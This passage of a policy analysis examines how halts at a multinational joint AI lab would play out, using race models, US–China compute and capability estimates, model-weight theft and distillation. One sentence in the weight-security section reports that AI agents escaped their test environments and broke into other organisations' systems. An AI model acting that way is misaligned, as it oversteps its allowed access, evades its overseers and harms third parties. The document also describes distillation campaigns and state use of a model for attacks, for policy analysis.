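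When the teams know one another's capabilities, the size of the lead limits how much safety the leader can choose without being undercut. If the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ*, for a payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *E*). The follower does better by undercutting whenever *s* is greater than *Δ*/*E*, so the leader keeps its safety at *Δ*/*E*, or at 1 if that is lower.

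With *E* = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the risk of disaster is 40%. A three-month halt shrinks the gap from 6 months to 3.3. If the lead shrinks in the same proportion, the risk rises to 67%. On this account, the worst time for the leader to leave is late in a halt, when it has lost much of its lead and is about to race a close rival.

The result mostly does not hold inside a joint lab. There is only one team at the frontier, and members that did not build the model can still use it, which amounts to lower enmity (*E*). Halving *E* to 0.5 would remove the risk at the original lead and cut it to 33% at the narrower one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging rival projects to reduce enmity. But this protection lasts only until a member leaves and the sharing ends.

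Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race, so the more capable state doesn't always win. They find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut safety sharply when they discover they are close. Making capabilities public raises the overall risk only when small leads nearly always decide the race. The model doesn't cover catching up, because each state's capability is fixed at the start and each state chooses its level of safety only once. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, as it could if both states resumed frontier training after an exit.

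In one of their historical cases, Soviet leaders in the late 1950s exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds, and the US responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 the US learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. A leading member would likewise act on its estimate of the trailing programme's progress, even if that estimate was too high. In the example, a leader that believed its rival had gained twice as much as it really had would expect to lose 41.5 units from a three-month halt instead of 28.3, and would leave.

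A close race may not be more dangerous than one with a clear leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower waits to deploy until it has caught up, so catching up raises the danger. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it deploys while still behind, and catching up makes it more careful. A halt that let a desperate follower catch up could therefore make a later race safer. Which case applies depends on how much the trailing government fears defeat, and its share in the lab's models ought to reduce that fear.

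### Would a leader let its rival catch up?

Unlike these three models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows a leader to pause and resume. Two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. The chance of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. In the paper's "pacing profile", a leader that has gone far enough pauses while the follower races, until either the follower or safety research catches up. Once the firms are level and close to the safety threshold, they both hold back. This restraint is stable and all-out racing is not when the risk is high. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and either can happen in between.

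So a leader that believes in the danger might accept the loss of its lead without any treaty. The follower's behaviour also looks less suspicious here, because the cooperative strategy has the follower keep training while the leader waits. The follower adds no danger until it passes the leader, since the danger depends only on the most advanced capability. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, as a trailing member's national programme might.

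Sharing output complicates this result because it makes members less afraid of one another but also less willing to stop. Suppose a firm's profits grow by 3% for each month of its own progress and fall by 2% for each month of its rival's, and safety research moves at half speed. Both firms then prefer pacing to racing once racing carries the equivalent of a constant 0.5% monthly risk of disaster. If the rival's progress did no harm, as might be true of partners in one lab, the threshold would be 1.5%, because progress would be worth more to both firms.

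In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that stopping is irreversible and that each firm may doubt whether its rival is rational enough ever to stop. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. If it is intermediate, they may either stop early or race to disaster. When news of a stop is delayed, each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. A joint lab avoids that problem for its own training, since one decision stops it for every member, but the problem remains for national programmes, where each government would prefer the other to shut down first. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also reduces the downside of waiting for the other side to stop.

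*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that fear of coming second can keep players racing however large the shared disaster would be. This is plausible if a player expects the disaster to be about as likely whoever builds the system, because the size of the disaster then hardly affects its choice. In the voting game, *B* would then be small for a leader that expected the trailing programme to train an equally dangerous model during the halt, and that leader would leave even if it agreed that the danger was real.

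### Would the trailing member keep its own programme?

A bad-faith halt requires a national programme that can use the time, and economists studying patent races have examined when a follower will keep competing. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that would both lose money if both kept researching until one of them won. The firm with a head start reaches the point where continuing is profitable before its rival does. The rival foresees that it will have to give up then, so it gives up at once, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A follower keeps competing only if it has some hope of getting ahead, which it may have because research goes through several stages and it could finish one first, or because the leader sees its effort only after a delay.

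The model assumes that a firm that stops research is out of the race, and a pause could only worsen the firm's position anyway. When the other members of a joint lab impose a halt, they pause work at the frontier, which gives a follower a hope of getting ahead that it would otherwise lack. A trailing government could therefore keep paying for a programme that it would otherwise have closed, just because halts are possible. But the patent race has a single prize, whereas a trailing member of a joint lab receives part of the output without winning. If its share is large enough, the government might close the programme after all.

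*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) explains why a leader might prefer its rival to keep some capability. In its model, the leader shares some of its discoveries in return for the follower staying out of the most dangerous work. Cash would not secure this agreement, because the follower knows that a leader far enough ahead would stop paying. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word. When the rewards for winning are high, the agreement works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

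A joint lab is a bargain of this sort, and a halt weakens it. The lab has nothing new to share during a halt, so the follower has less reason to hold back. The gap may also shrink until the follower prefers to race.

### Partners that race to learn

Business alliances are closer to a joint lab, because the partners own the work together and remain rivals outside it. In *The dynamics of learning alliances*, Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998) distinguish an alliance's common benefits from private ones, which a firm gets by applying what it learned from its partner to its own business outside the alliance. They conclude that rivalry within the alliance is worst when a firm's private benefits are high relative to the common ones. A joint lab's models are the common benefit, and a member's progress towards independence is a private one. For the trailing member in the example, a month of catching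 up is worth twice its share of a month's output.

Businesses usually fear that the faster learner in an alliance will take what it needs and leave. *Common and Private Goals in Learning Alliances* (Kapmeier, 2005) simulates two firms that agree to produce 30 patents together. When one firm also wanted enough knowledge for ten patents of its own, it stopped sharing late, and the firms still met their joint target. When it wanted enough for only two, it got what it needed soon after the start and stopped sharing, and its partner began withdrawing scientists around week 17. These preliminary simulation results suggest that a member with modest private aims may lose interest in the common work sooner than one with large aims.

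A joint lab would partly reverse this pattern. A trailing member learns from the lab while it works, but its own programme narrows the gap when the lab stops, so the member has reason to stay and vote for halts. The leader is the member most likely to leave, because it has the most to teach the others.

Learning races also seem rarer than the theory implies. Inkpen (2000), in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances*, criticised the framework as somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. According to Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, only a few firms appear to enter alliances with a race in mind. A firm that expects to lose a race has little reason to join, so a stronger partner that wants its cooperation may have to limit its own learning or help the weaker firm learn. Toyota, for example, taught its manufacturing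 methods to its competitor General Motors.

Arora and colleagues also show that what each partner could get by leaving affects how they divide the gains, even if neither leaves. A trailing member could therefore use a narrower gap as leverage over the lab without leaving.

The leading member has a similar option short of leaving, which the two-move game omits. When the mould maker Nypro worked with a Johnson & Johnson division on disposable contact lenses, its senior managers resisted integrating the two engineering teams more closely because they feared for Nypro's trade secrets and bargaining position. A leading state that expected bad-faith halts could likewise keep its best researchers and methods at home. The lab would then produce less, so the other members would lose less from a halt. If the lab's output fell by half, a trailing member that valued a month of catching up at 0.7 units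 would gain from a needless halt, which it would not have done before.

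## How much national programmes could achieve while the joint lab stands still

The examples so far used invented numbers for the gap and for the pace of a trailing programme. The US and China are the only pair of states for which researchers have enough data to estimate these numbers. They have the largest AI sectors, and outsiders have spent years testing their models and counting their chips. The two countries share no lab, but China can stand in for a trailing member with a serious national programme.

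### How far behind China is

Recent estimates put Chinese developers three to nine months behind American ones. The analyst Dan Wang gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026). The AI Futures Project's estimate, used earlier, is four to eight months. Its *Why America Wins* defends a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028, despite stealing American algorithms and finished models. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation.

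The simplest way to measure the gap is to count the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese one of similar ability. This leaves out models that developers haven't released. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published scores for three unreleased models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the best of them scored 186.3 in November on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, scored 179.4. The unreleased models improved by about 3.5 points a month from August to November, so comparing public models would understate the American lead by about two months, unless Chinese developers are also holding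 back better models.

An index allows a finer comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) gives a method for placing models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. The gap is then the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. But the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4. Claude models gained about 1.8 points a month between February 2025 and June 2026, and at that pace the margin covers nearly four months. Epoch AI also found that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, so a ten-point deficit now amounts to about half as many months as it did then.

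Governments can also test foreign models themselves with questions they never publish. Developers cannot tune their models to these questions, so the tests should show a wider gap than public benchmarks do wherever a trailing developer has trained for those benchmarks.

These uncertainties are as large as the effect of a short halt. A leading member asked to accept a three-month halt might not know whether its rival started three or nine months behind.

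### How much more compute the US has

Estimates put American compute at about five to ten times China's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogued more than 500 systems and found about 75% of their performance in the US and 15% in China. Wang puts the ratio at seven to one, and *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how much American compute Chinese companies use unless it makes sellers and cloud providers identify their customers. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compared the chips installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including chips they rent abroad.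 It estimated that the ratio would peak at seven to one in 2027 if US controls are lenient.

The gap is wider for single sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. By Epoch AI's count, Horinger is 27 months behind the world record for a single site, which stood at 80,000 in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 by early 2028, but the world's largest site had passed that level by February 2025.

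Chinese developers have made up some of the shortfall by renting American chips in data centres outside China. A US rule of November 2026 requires licences for such rentals and also limits Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. The leading member of a joint lab could restrict rentals in the same way, so a trailing member that planned to catch up on rented chips would need the leader to keep allowing it throughout the halt.

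### Why a compute lead might outlast a halt

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that this advantage would probably let the US slow down without losing out to China, because its lead is a few months in research but several years in compute. By "pacing" he means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that companies spend on it, while they go on deploying AI. He takes the safety case for pacing for granted and considers only how it would affect competition with China.

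He first says that he thinks slowing down may lose companies almost no time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided these problems. Slowing down would also give American companies time to protect their models and methods from theft. He considers their lead illusory without that protection.

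Parrack puts the US advantage in compute at nine to one. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers, but research speeds up less than proportionally because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. This is close to a square-root rule, in which four times the compute doubles the speed.

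If the US lab spent its whole lead on safety work, it would be level with its rival. It could then match the rival's research speed with 29% of its own compute (1/3.5). With 57%, it would have twice the rival's research compute and, by the square-root rule, would progress about 1.4 times as fast as the rival.

The rest of the chips could run AI workers. If both countries' models were equally good, the US could deploy nine times as many as China, which Parrack thinks is enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. His ratio rises to 17 if China puts half of its compute into research and the US matches that amount. If China has one unit of compute and the US nine, China has half a unit left for deployment and the US has 8.5. This assumes that the US does the matching research only once. If four American labs each did it separately, the ratio would be 14.

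Parrack's estimate can also replace the invented value of *r*, the pace of the trailing lab's own research, in the earlier model. A Chinese lab that does research at 1/1.9 of the American speed has an *r* of about 0.53, close to the 0.5 used in the examples and well above the 0.2 or so that fits Gan's assumptions. But a joint lab would be faster than any company. If it had three times the compute of the leading US lab, the Chinese lab's *r* would be only 0.31 under the square-root rule, and the Chinese lab would make about one month of progress on its own during a three-month halt.

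Under Parrack's pacing, the US keeps doing research at a speed it chooses, so its chips still give it an advantage. But during a full halt, the joint lab's chips produce no frontier research. The leading member's compute protects its lead only if its national programme keeps running, or after the lab restarts.

### Three ways the argument could fail

Parrack raises the possibility that China pools its compute and the US cannot. By his figures, a single US lab would need more than a ninth of all American compute to stay ahead of a China that put every chip into one project. That share would be hard to reach in a country with several frontier developers. If China pooled only half its chips, the US lab would need more than an eighteenth. Pooling also takes chips away from serving customers. A joint lab partly reverses the concern, because it lets the US and its allies pool their own compute,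 but during a halt that compute sits idle while a rival's stays in use.

Export controls could also fail while the US is going slowly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Rhodium Group's two scenarios show how much depends on US policy. In one, the US trades access to its computing power for revenue and influence. In the other, it stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws its licences for H200 exports. The last column below applies the square-root rule to the national totals, as if each country pooled all its computing power.

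| US policy | Chinese chip production | US compute advantage in 2030 | Advantage in research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades access | Grows quickly | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| Trades access | Grows slowly | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| Strict controls | Grows quickly | 5 times | 2.2 times |
| Strict controls | Grows slowly | 17 times | 4.1 times |

The US keeps an advantage in every row. Even the worst case doesn't occur until 2030, so a failure of controls is mostly dangerous if a halt lasts for years.

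The remaining danger is that the US loses its lead by accident. Estimates of the gap are so rough that a government that meant to keep a three-month lead might never have had one. Parrack's point about deployment applies here, since the US would still have nine times as many AI workers if the rival's models were as good as its own. But that advantage would help little if the rival's models were clearly better at one decisive task, such as breaking into computer networks. Rhodium Group describes the central disagreement as whether AI that builds its own successors gives the frontrunner a decisive lead or takes effect gradually. The US would have time to use its chips to recover if the effects were gradual, but if the lead were decisive, falling a few months behind at the wrong moment could lose it more than its chips could win back.

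### If algorithms matter more than chips

All this assumes that progress depends heavily on compute, which Kaplan's article gives a reason to doubt. He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 FLOP. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single training run.

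A Chinese company could manage a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 35% of that. At this rate Horinger could complete the run in about six weeks. It might take considerably longer in practice, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. A less efficient developer would also need more operations for the same result. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

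Intelsat for AGI allows national programmes up to 10^27 FLOP without permission. By Kaplan's figures, that is more than ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used, so a member could continue frontier-level work at home throughout a halt without breaking a rule. MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times lower than Kaplan's figure and would stop such work for now.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. After a little over two and a half years at that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under MAGIC's limit.

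The same calculation gives the time a trailing programme would need to match a frozen lab whose models were too large for it to copy directly. If the lab's best model took *d* times as much compute as the programme can spare for one run, and the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor of *e* each year, the wait in months is 12 × ln *d* / ln *e*.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait if the lab used 3.5 times as much | Wait if the lab used 9 times as much |
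|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13.7 months | 24.0 months |
| 6-fold | 8.4 months | 14.7 months |
| 16-fold | 5.4 months | 9.5 months |
| 60-fold | 3.7 months | 6.4 months |

The threefold rate comes from earlier work on pre-training between 2012 and 2023. The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at how quickly developers find ways to match existing capabilities with less compute, as a follower would need to do. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that most of the result comes from a few models, chiefly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weak algorithms. Later models could therefore easily be more efficient. The objection is persuasive for a well-run joint lab, whose models would have less waste to remove, so sixfold seems the better guide.

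Even the sixfold row overstates how fast the trailing programme could progress. It assumes that the programme starts with all the knowledge the lab had when the halt began, and that algorithms then improve as fast as they did when the whole industry was working on them. If they improved half as fast, each wait would double.

Smaller improvements would come sooner, because some need no new large model. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, can greatly improve an existing model. Three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training. 机器之心 reported that their scores on Anthropic's index still rose from 130 to 140.5. A trailing state could use a halt to train models it already has in this way.

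Compute still matters, because developers need it to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of spending on compute. In this model, growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute. If so, a trailing state with a fixed stock of chips would progress more slowly during a long halt, even with excellent researchers.

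McCandlish, by contrast, expects that progress may accelerate as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this kind of runaway progress does not occur, so their model cannot show whether it would. But AIs that do research also run on chips, and a state with a ninth of the compute can run about a ninth as many. Better algorithms therefore make it easier for a trailing state to stay competitive during a halt than its share of the chips suggests, but how fast it can find them still depends on that share.

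### What builds up while training stops

Data centre construction continues during a halt to training. If the largest data centres kept doubling in size every seven months, they would be 3.3 times as large by the end of a year's halt. Horinger's planned expansion is much slower, a factor of 1.7 by early 2028. The member that already buys the most chips would gain the most new ones during the halt.

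China would find it hard to change this quickly. Epoch AI compares Huawei's and Nvidia's supplies of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and the computing power each company gets per gigabyte. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but should have only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises from nearly three times to nine. Multiplied together, these figures put Huawei's output of computing power at about half a per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and one per cent in 2028. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing technology by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip of that kind is not due until 2030.

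Electricity favours China more. Horinger's expansion would double its power but add only 74% more computing capacity, a trade-off that suits a country with plenty of power and few good chips. Rhodium Group notes a growing backlash against new data centres in the US. A halt of several years would give China time to build power stations and chip factories, but a halt of several months would mostly let it finish buildings it had already started.

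Ideas also accumulate during a halt, because researchers can keep working on theory and running small experiments. The first large run afterwards can use everything they have found. Any member can use published ideas, but the one with the most chips can test more of them at once and put the best into a bigger model, so the US could advance fastest when training resumed. Rhodium Group expects the US compute advantage over China to reach 12 to one in 2027 under strict controls. By the square-root rule, that would make US research about 3.5 times as fast as China's if each country pooled its chips. A trailing rival would have good reason to fear the end of a halt, and might prefer to prolong it or to agree on a slow restart in advance.

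### Whether a halt would help Britain, Japan or the EU

Allies of the US have much less computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the UK, Germany and Japan, once prominent in supercomputing, now play marginal roles. All the countries outside the US and China together had about 10% of the performance in its data, and the US had 7.5 times as much. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

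Some measures overstate Britain's strength. Epoch AI's capability data list Gemini 3 Pro as a British model because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the model belongs to an American company. Many of the researchers behind it do work in the UK, an advantage few other trailing members could match. To run an independent programme, the British government would have to persuade those researchers to leave the company and then find them chips.

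EFAI, the European laboratory, could buy roughly 12,000 H100-equivalents if it spent its private partners' reported €800 million all at once. This assumes the same price per unit of capacity as Horinger, which cost about $6.4 billion. A single run of 10^26 FLOP on them would take more than nine months. EFAI will also have public supercomputers, so it could do more than this estimate suggests.

A halt of a few months would therefore leave these countries about where they were. They could improve existing models, sign contracts for chips and recruit staff, but they could not build a large data centre, let alone train a frontier model in it. Horinger needs more than a year to add 60,000 H100-equivalents on an existing site. If American and Chinese programmes continued during the halt, the allies would fall further behind both. Only a halt of two years or more would give them time to build anything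 lasting, and they would have to pay for it while also funding a joint lab that produced nothing new.

An ally that hosts some of the joint lab's data centres could take control of them instead of building its own. If the lab in Intelsat for AGI were as large as Colossus 2 and the eight founders other than the US hosted equal shares of their half, each would have about 72,000 H100-equivalents within its borders, nearly as many as Horinger. These chips would not be used for frontier training during a halt, so a government that took over its share could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks, far sooner than it could build the same capacity itself.

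## What knowledge and model weights could reach a member during a halt

A trailing programme with enough chips still needs to know how to use them, and it could learn much of that from the joint lab. It could copy the lab's model weights, distil its models, take back the staff it lent, use shared research and code, or learn from inspections. Most of these leaks could happen at any time, but a halt makes every leak more valuable. A halt also causes some leaks itself, because it leaves researchers idle and brings inspectors into data centres.

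A stolen model normally starts to go out of date at once because the lab keeps training, and a programme that is usually six months behind will have an equally good model of its own after six months. During a halt, the stolen model stays level with the lab's best model until training resumes.

A programme gains more if it can build on what it takes. The table uses the earlier example of a programme that works at half the lab's pace and is usually six months behind. It makes the generous assumption that the leak brings the programme level with the lab on the first day, in methods as well as models.

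| Situation | Position without the leak | Position with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, no halt | 6.0 months behind | 1.3 months behind |
| Three months of halt | 3.3 months behind | 1.5 months ahead |
| One year, no halt | 6.0 months behind | 3.8 months behind |
| One year of halt | 1.8 months ahead | 6.0 months ahead |

After three months, the leak has gained the trailing state just under five months of progress whether or not the lab halts, but the state takes the lead only if the lab halts. After a year, the gain is 4.2 months with a halt and 2.2 without, because a lab that keeps training rebuilds its advantage. An early leak helps the state most. A leak on the last day of a halt brings the state level with the lab just as the lab resumes training.

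### Copied weights

A member that obtains a copy of the weights can skip the training run and needs only the software and chips to run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100s. The 12,000 or so H100-equivalents that EFAI's private money might buy could run about 900 copies. Stolen weights would therefore help even a member with far too few chips to train such a model. The member could train the copy further, but would not learn from it how to build the next model.

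*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, listed 38 kinds of attack that could expose weights and set out five levels of security. The highest level should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought that reaching it would take years and probably require help from governments.

Attackers and defenders have both become more capable since then. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025), a statement to the US Senate by the company's head of national security. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with the company's Mythos Preview model than in all of 2025. In the summer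 of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, so developers must now also guard against their own models. In October Parrack still thought that frontier labs were not on track to withstand attacks by a state and would probably need help.

Developers have limited how much data can leave their systems, but this defence works less well during a halt. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025, as part of protections aimed mainly at attackers less capable than the leading states. The limits slow the theft of model weights. If only five gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed, stealing a terabyte would take 200 days. Normally the model would be more than six months old by then, but in a long halt it would still be the lab's best.

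Membership could make theft much easier for a state that hosts some of the lab's computing capacity. Intelsat for AGI proposes putting half of that capacity in the territory of founders other than the US. A host government controls the building, the guards and the power supply, and its citizens may work inside. A member that hosts nothing and uses the lab's models over the internet has little more opportunity for theft than an outsider.

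The halted run leaves a partly trained model. Nobody can distil it from outside because it has no users, but a member that copied the weights could finish the training at home. If the lab stopped because this model looked dangerous, the theft would also put the danger where the other members could not stop it.

### Distillation from deployed models

Distillation is slower and transfers less. The receiver needs a fairly good model to start with, compute to train it, and researchers who can work out which of the stronger model's answers help.

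American developers disclosed large campaigns of this kind in 2026. In February, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That averages about 640,000 a day.

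These counts come from the accusers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, puts the total at 44.8 million or more and notes that nobody has independently verified it. But some evidence comes from Chinese sources. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese rivals.

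It is harder to say how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the campaigns disclosed in February. That would be a substantial amount, since Olmo 3, an open American model, used about 20 billion tokens for one comparable stage of training. On the same assumptions, the Alibaba campaign would have yielded roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens. DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, was too small to matter much.

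Quantity is a crude measure, though, because Interconnects points out that a strong model's answers sometimes make the model trained on them worse, for reasons that take research to understand. Distillation also cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and generating those attempts uses most of the compute. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, similarly argues from experience at Zyphra, which also distils other models, that copied answers mostly prepare a model for reinforcement learning and that the big improvements come afterwards.

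Beren also thinks that Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write the same material, and that they distil only because it is cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* casts doubt on this, reporting that one Chinese team tried domestic data suppliers and found the quality too poor to be worth the time. Cutting off distillation would raise a trailing programme's costs if Beren is right, and would also slow the programme down if the team's experience is typical.

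Sources also disagree about how close a distilled model can get to the original. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models appear comparable on selected benchmarks but are not. Later results fit that view. In late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis added unpublished questions and more realistic software tasks to its index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi had ranked fourth on the old version, but the best Chinese model is now twelfth, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. The fall could equally mean that the company had tuned its model to the older tests. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argues that the memorandum's claim no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

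On the Epoch Capabilities Index, China's deficit shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025. As SCSP cautions, these scores do not separate China's own engineering from what it copied. The deficit was smallest more than a year before the Alibaba campaign, so that campaign cannot explain how China first got close, though earlier copying might.

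Members of a joint lab would not need fraudulent accounts to use its models. Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude since September 2025, but a joint lab could hardly bar its own owners. It could limit and monitor each member's use, though honest use might look much like the Alibaba campaign. If 100,000 officials in one government each sent seven requests a day, they would exceed that campaign's daily volume.

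A halt limits distillation in one way, because no new model arrives for a follower to learn from. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that distillers get much more from a new model than from an old one. A halt does not cause distillation, but it gives the follower longer to learn from the last model.

### What the gap would be if American labs slowed

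Some of China's progress comes from American models, so today's gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to what would happen in a slowdown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it is better to ask how large the gap would be if American labs slowed. They mean a slowdown without China's agreement, in which American companies hold back to gain time for safety and security work.

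They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement-learning environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring), espionage, returning researchers, and American models' help with research. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

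The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, and the earlier model of catching up supports it. But a halt would end only some of the benefits China gets from the US. Smuggled chips keep working when American training stops, and companies can keep using practice tasks they have already bought. Chinese developers can also keep using American models for research as long as they have access to them. Only the gains from distillation and stolen research secrets run out, because they depend on a lead that is no longer growing. A country that owes most of its capability to the US could therefore still progress quickly during a halt.

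MTS Live's *America First* is more hopeful. It suggests that the US could slow the whole world without a treaty if Chinese progress follows American progress closely enough. The article calls this speculation and proposes testing it by measuring how much of each new foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American ones. No such measurement exists, and Gan's rough figure of 80% for spillover does not separate out distillation.

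The possible benefit of better security depends on how much of a programme's progress comes from spillover. If new protections halved the spillover rate on the day a halt began, a programme that got 80% of its progress from spillover would need 16.5 months to catch up instead of 12. One that got half of its progress from spillover would need 9.7 months instead of 8.3.

Anthropic is much more optimistic. Its *2028* paper argues that closing off both distillation and evasive access to chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, up from several months today. Anthropic sells the models that its rivals are copying, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The estimate also covers both measures together, and they overlap because distillation requires a minimum amount of compute. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that in June 2026 US export controls still did not cover distillation at scale.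 Interconnects doubts that anyone could fully prevent distillation and expects limits on chips to achieve more.

For a joint lab, the same distinction is between what a member can do alone and what it gets from the lab. A member that takes its researchers home during a halt can do more alone, because they bring part of the lab's knowledge with them.

### Returning staff

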